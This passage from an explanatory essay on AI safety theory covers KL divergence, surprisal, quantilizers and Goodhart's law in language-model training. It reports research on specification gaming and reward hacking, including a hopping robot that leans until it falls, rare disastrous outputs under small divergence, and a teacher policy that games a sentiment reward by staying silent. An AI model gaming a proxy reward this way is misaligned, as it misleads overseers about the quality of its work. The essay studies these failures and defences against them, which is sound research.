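In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught four chat models new facts from documents. KL divergence had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting on one set of documents but often a negative one on the other. There were only six runs for each combination of model and dataset. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning made little difference to how much ability the models lost in instruction following, mathematics and programming. The prediction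 from *RL's Razor* may hold best when researchers compare ways of learning the same skill.

### What surprisal adds

Because KL divergence is surprisal under the reference minus the policy's own entropy, policies with the same divergence can write very different text. In this invented example, all values are in bits per token:

| Policy | Own entropy | Surprisal under the reference | KL divergence |
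|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Narrow and typical | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Varied and strange | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Narrow and strange | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The narrow, typical policy is 100 bits from the reference over a 500-token reply, but its replies are more probable under the reference policy than the reference policy's own replies usually are. It has mainly lost variety. The narrow, strange policy has the same entropy but writes text that the reference policy would almost never produce.

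Reinforcement learning on mathematics often seems to narrow a model's output to answers that were already typical of its base model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured how likely trained models' answers were under their base models, and found that they closely matched the more likely of the base models' own answers. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that as training progressed, the models' answers became steadily more likely under the base model, while the base model's original solutions, both right and wrong, became less likely under the trained model.

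These results fit the finding that entropy falls quickly when training reinforces what a model already tends to do, but they don't rule out new behavior in trained models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of solution routes models used per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained models' answers took a route that was absent from the base model's samples. Some of these routes may have been rare in the base model rather than new. If a base model uses a route once in 1,000 replies, a sample of 100 replies will miss it 90% of the time. Average surprisal can also stay low even when a few answers are highly unusual.

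Some reasoning models may be examples of the narrow, strange kind. After extensive reinforcement learning, a few have written odd language in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before an answer. One proposed explanation is that training rewards short reasoning, which teaches models to pack more information into each token. If so, the entropy of their reasoning should rise.

An informal comparison of Qwen models found the opposite. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning, the chain of thought had about 0.7 bits less entropy than in an instruction-tuned version. Qwen3-8B's chain of thought also had lower entropy than its ordinary answers and than text from its base model.

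This is weak evidence about output entropy because the comparison measured only how often each token appeared. A model reciting a long book from memory uses many different tokens, so it scores high on this measure even though its next token is almost certain. Ordinary answers may also score higher only because they contain more varied adjectives and other decoration. The comparison covered finished models, not stages of a single training run, and it did not measure how surprising the reasoning was to a base model.

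The evidence that the text is strange is also weak. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* re-examined an experiment in which R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each and GPT-4o rated how illegible its reasoning was. The original illegibility scores averaged 4.3, and about a fifth of the replies scored 7 or higher. In a repeat with a different company hosting R1, the average fell to 2.3, no reply scored above 5, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%.

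The original researcher accepted that a faulty hosting setup had probably contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Much of the strangeness therefore seems to have come from how a company hosted the model, not from how the model was trained. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing the behaviour with open models, but notes that illegible reasoning has appeared in OpenAI's models.

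Illegibility ratings also don't measure surprisal. Dense mathematical notation can be hard for a person to read but easy for a base model to predict, and a clear sentence can be very improbable in its context. To find out whether a strange chain of thought is far from the reference policy, researchers would have to compare its probability under the base model with its probability under the trained model.

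## Quantilizers: selecting from a human-like distribution within a bound

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low even when one rare output has become vastly more likely. A quantilizer is a policy that directly limits how much more likely any output can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

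The proposal responds to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that might cause a crash while pursuing its only goal, winning money on the stock market. An action can score highly because it is good or because the score leaves something out, and a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action favours both kinds of action. Researchers still cite quantilizers as a way to avoid this problem, for example in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026).

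### How the bound works

A quantilizer needs a score for each action and a reference distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference distribution, and samples from those in their original proportions. With q = 1, it samples from the whole reference distribution. As q approaches zero, its choices narrow to the best action in that distribution.

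The probabilities of the remaining actions have to add up to 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. An action on the boundary may keep only part of its probability, and the rest get none. For every action x, therefore,

π(x) ≤ ρ(x)/q.

Suppose each action also has a hidden cost c(x), zero or positive, that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

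Σ π(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ ρ(x)c(x).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, or 100 times for q = 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know what the costs are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the designer doesn't need to trust any individual action either, only the distribution as a whole.

If a judge ranks the four replies from the first section in the order D, C, B, A, D and C make up exactly the top 10%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives C 99% of the time and D 1% of the time. It gives D ten times as often as the reference policy does, while the policy "always D" gives it a thousand times as often.

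A language model can apply the same rule by sampling. Suppose it writes 1,000 replies and picks one of the ten best at random. A given reply x appears 1,000ρ(x) times on average, and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so x becomes at most 100 times as likely. Best-of-n always picks the top reply, so it makes any reply at most n times as likely.

### Strong selection with high entropy

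With a million equally likely actions, the reference policy has 19.9 bits of entropy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses evenly among the best 10,000 and still has 13.3 bits. The selection lowers the entropy by 6.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 100. This is also the KL divergence of the quantilizer from the reference policy, because every remaining action is 100 times as likely as before.

If the reference policy has a million equally likely actions and q is 0.01, every action the quantilizer takes is in the top 1%, yet two samples match only once in 10,000 tries. With only 100 equally likely actions, the same q would leave a single action and no entropy. The strength of selection, the KL divergence and the cost bound would be the same in both cases, so the quantilizer's entropy mostly reflects how varied the reference policy was.

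A policy can also keep nearly all its entropy and break the bound. Suppose it moves 1% of the probability, drawn evenly from the million actions, onto one of them. Its entropy is still 19.8 bits, but that action is now about 10,000 times as likely.

### What the guarantee assumes

Taylor also proved that quantilizers achieve the highest expected score of any policy whose expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. Because those costs might all fall on a single action, the guarantee requires capping each action's probability at ρ(x)/q. Under these caps, the highest expected score comes from giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, until the probability runs out, which produces a quantilizer. *Another view of quantilizers* derives the same policy by assuming that the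 score is accurate only on average over the reference distribution and choosing the policy with the best worst-case result.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the assumptions behind a lower bound on a quantilizer's performance. Performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the system can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. The implicit reward must lower the reference policy's performance by at most k on average, and it must have an upper limit. If that limit is zero, a quantilizer's performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q.

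Suppose k is 1 point and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 15 points of explicit reward. The possible loss is 10 points, so its performance is at least 5. Reducing q to 0.01 raises the possible loss to 100 points, so the guarantee improves only if explicit reward rises above 105.

The upper limit matters because hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harms in the reference policy's average. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and the other half a hidden harm of 999. The reference policy gains 0.5 points on average, but if the harmful half scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses 999. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. When they have a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee.

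Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers outperformed reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

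The theoretical guarantee applied only to the third task, a pinball game, and even there the quantilizers showed no advantage over imitation. They were networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal policy. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games, which is very little training data.

The bound also covers only one choice. If a policy makes ten choices in a row and quantilizes each with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing over complete ten-step plans would keep the factor at 10. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

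Language models have the same problem with tokens. A policy that makes each token at most twice as likely can make a 20-token text about a million times as likely. A 500-token reply stays within a factor of 100 only if its tokens' likelihood ratios average no more than about 1.009. A per-token limit therefore has to be extremely tight to usefully bound a whole reply.

### Small divergences and rare disasters

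Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference policy, and another policy moves 1% of its probability onto it. The KL divergence is

0.01 log₂(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.22 bits,

although the disaster has become ten million times as likely. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 6.64 bits, about thirty times as much, but it causes the disaster at most once in ten million tries. If the disaster costs $1 trillion, the expected cost is $1,000 under the reference policy, at most $100,000 under the quantilizer and $10 billion under the policy with the small divergence.

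Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied when a learned reward gives a policy an incentive to make this kind of change. They model the reward as the true quality of a reply plus an error. They found that the incentive depends on whether the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Formally, eˢˣ P(reward > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s.

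For example, suppose the reference policy's replies score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise keeps the replies' proportions. Its high-scoring replies contribute at least 10 points to the average reward, however large t is. The table compares the KL divergence of this change with its divergence when the original probability is e⁻ᵗ, which isn't heavy-tailed:

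| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail (1/t³) | KL divergence, light tail (e⁻ᵗ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.22 bits | 14.3 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0004 bits | 14.4 bits |

With a heavy tail, the divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, while the gain in reward stays at about 10 points or more. If the gain increases more slowly than the threshold, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence. If the extreme rewards are errors, the replies are no better on average than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If instead the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty improves true quality without limit.

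They found the same contrast when they kept only replies whose reward exceeded a threshold, as a quantilizer does. When errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to the reference policy's level. So the 1/q bound can limit the harm from a bad score without ensuring any benefit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

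Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues had a Llama chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, which implies a light tail. Scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. A sample of 16,000 would usually miss an error that occurs once in a billion replies, so they also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but raise average reward by only about 0.02 points.

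The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and other reward models may behave differently. The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of quality is a bigger problem. If it held and the errors were light-tailed, heavy optimization shouldn't have lowered quality in the OpenAI experiments in the previous section. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality.

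Even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality can spoil the result. If the reward model makes errors only on mediocre replies, the highest scores come mainly from mediocre replies with large errors.

The theorem shows that harmful policies exist close to the reference policy, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit, such as the right-or-wrong checks in RLVR, rules out catastrophic Goodhart. The upper limit restricts how much reward a policy can gain from a rare outcome, but it doesn't restrict how much damage that outcome can do.

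### Distances that give more weight to rare outcomes

The chi-squared divergence is the average of π(x)/ρ(x) − 1 over the policy's own outputs. It averages the likelihood ratio itself, while KL averages its logarithm, so a very large ratio raises the chi-squared divergence much more than it raises KL. The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the policy that moves 1% onto the disaster and 99 for the quantilizer with q = 0.01.

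Another way to compare the measures is to set a limit on each equal to the quantilizer's own value, and then calculate the highest chance of the one-in-a-billion disaster that the limit allows:

| Limit | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 6.64 bits | About 1 in 4 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | About 1 in 3,200 |
| Likelihood ratio of 100 | 1 in 10 million |

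Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how rare each reply was, so moving 1% onto a common reply counts the same as moving 1% onto a rare, disastrous one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reward-maximizing policy under a total variation limit raises the probability only of the actions with the highest expected reward. If the reward is faulty, these may be the actions that most need limiting.

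Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect the chi-squared divergence to true performance. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under the reference policy. If the proxy reward rises by g, the true reward rises by at least

(1/r)[g − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with both rewards in units of their standard deviations under the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If the same gain takes a divergence of 4, the formula gives −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

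Laidlaw and colleagues apply this measure to the states a policy visits as well as to its actions, because small differences in its actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, since the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Its individual actions looked normal, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

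They trained policies for this task with different penalties. The scores below are median true rewards in thousands, and values closer to zero are better:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

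With the penalty on states and actions, the policy performed close to one trained on the true reward. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which is harder to identify when the true reward is unknown, but this penalty also worked over a fairly wide range of strengths. It needs an additional network to estimate the distance, because calculating the distribution of visited states exactly isn't possible in tasks like this.

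For a chatbot that writes a single reply, measuring distance over actions is equivalent to measuring it over states, so only the choice between KL and chi-squared matters. In a test with a language model, the true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. This difference is small, given that results with the KL penalty typically varied by 0.27 between runs. The choice between actions and states should matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

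### A learned imitator as the reference

All these limits are relative to the reference policy. If one in 1,000 of a base model's replies contains dangerous advice, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can give such advice in up to a tenth of its replies. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from, and how a designer would estimate its expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

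Human behaviour is a natural base distribution for a quantilizer, but developers have only a model that imitates it. Suppose the model matches human behaviour except that it gives a probability of 0.1% to an action people never take. The KL divergence of human behaviour from the model is only 0.0014 bits, so the model is an excellent imitator by that measure. But a policy that copies the model exactly has infinite KL divergence from human behaviour, because it sometimes does something people never do. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of the model's distribution could take that action 10% of the time.

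Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator would have this problem. They consider an imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and favours those with short descriptions. One hypothesis is that people always behave normally. Another is that they behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximizes reward. Past data can't distinguish between these hypotheses because both fit it equally well.

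If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy can therefore switch to maximizing reward after the event with a KL divergence from the imitator of roughly 20 bits in total, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

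A likelihood-ratio bound is harder to exploit in this way. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 over complete plans could raise the chance of such behaviour from about one in a million to one in 10,000, while a KL budget of 20 bits could make it certain. One in 10,000 may still be too high if the result would be catastrophic.

The danger comes from optimizing against the imitator, which would rarely produce the behaviour on its own. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators alone would probably not cause human extinction.

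The ideal imitator is far from any real system, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open base model. Mixtral played a student, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

The teacher learned to say nothing. When the student also said nothing, the sentiment model rated the empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less reliably.

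Cohen and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would have such a silent teacher. If so, even when the policy was within 10 nats of Mixtral, it was more than 10 nats from the human writing that Mixtral imitates. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model over the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time. It rated the original more complex or unpredictable 96% of the time, so in this case optimization produced more predictable behaviour.

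In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but the teacher was silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the total divergence. Their experiment supports the claim that a small divergence is enough for a policy to steer an imitator into simple, unnatural behaviour. It doesn't show that the most rewarding strategies are usually simple, which the theory also requires, and the behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, was far from catastrophic.

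The proposed solution is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0%, 10% and 20%, the imitator gives it 0%. When the hypotheses differ, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

As long as the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never makes an action more likely than people would. So a policy that stays within a factor of 100 of the imitator stays within a factor of 100 of human behaviour, and a KL limit carries over in the same way. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a limit on such an imitator's KL divergence from the demonstrator, which grows roughly with t^(2/3) over t steps. A thousand times as many steps therefore raise the total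 limit a hundredfold but cut the average per step to a tenth. The probability that the imitator asks for help also falls toward zero over time. But Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build this imitator, and they are reluctant to substitute a group of ordinary models where a catastrophe is possible.

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this objection. They aim for somewhat superhuman performance that isn't catastrophic, and they expect any such limit to reduce the AI's ability somewhat.

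Another commenter argued that people can judge results in situations where they can't say what normal behaviour would be. A person could reward a cure for malaria even if no person would take the steps that led to it. This is an advantage of rewards over imitation, but a person who rewards only the result can miss harmful side effects, which are the reason for having a reference policy.

A third suggestion was to apply the KL penalty at several scales, from tokens to high-level summaries, because a conversation full of silence would look strange in summary. The divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the full texts, so a limit on summaries would have to be tighter than the limit on the text to have any effect. It would also inherit the imitator's mistakes about which summaries are normal.
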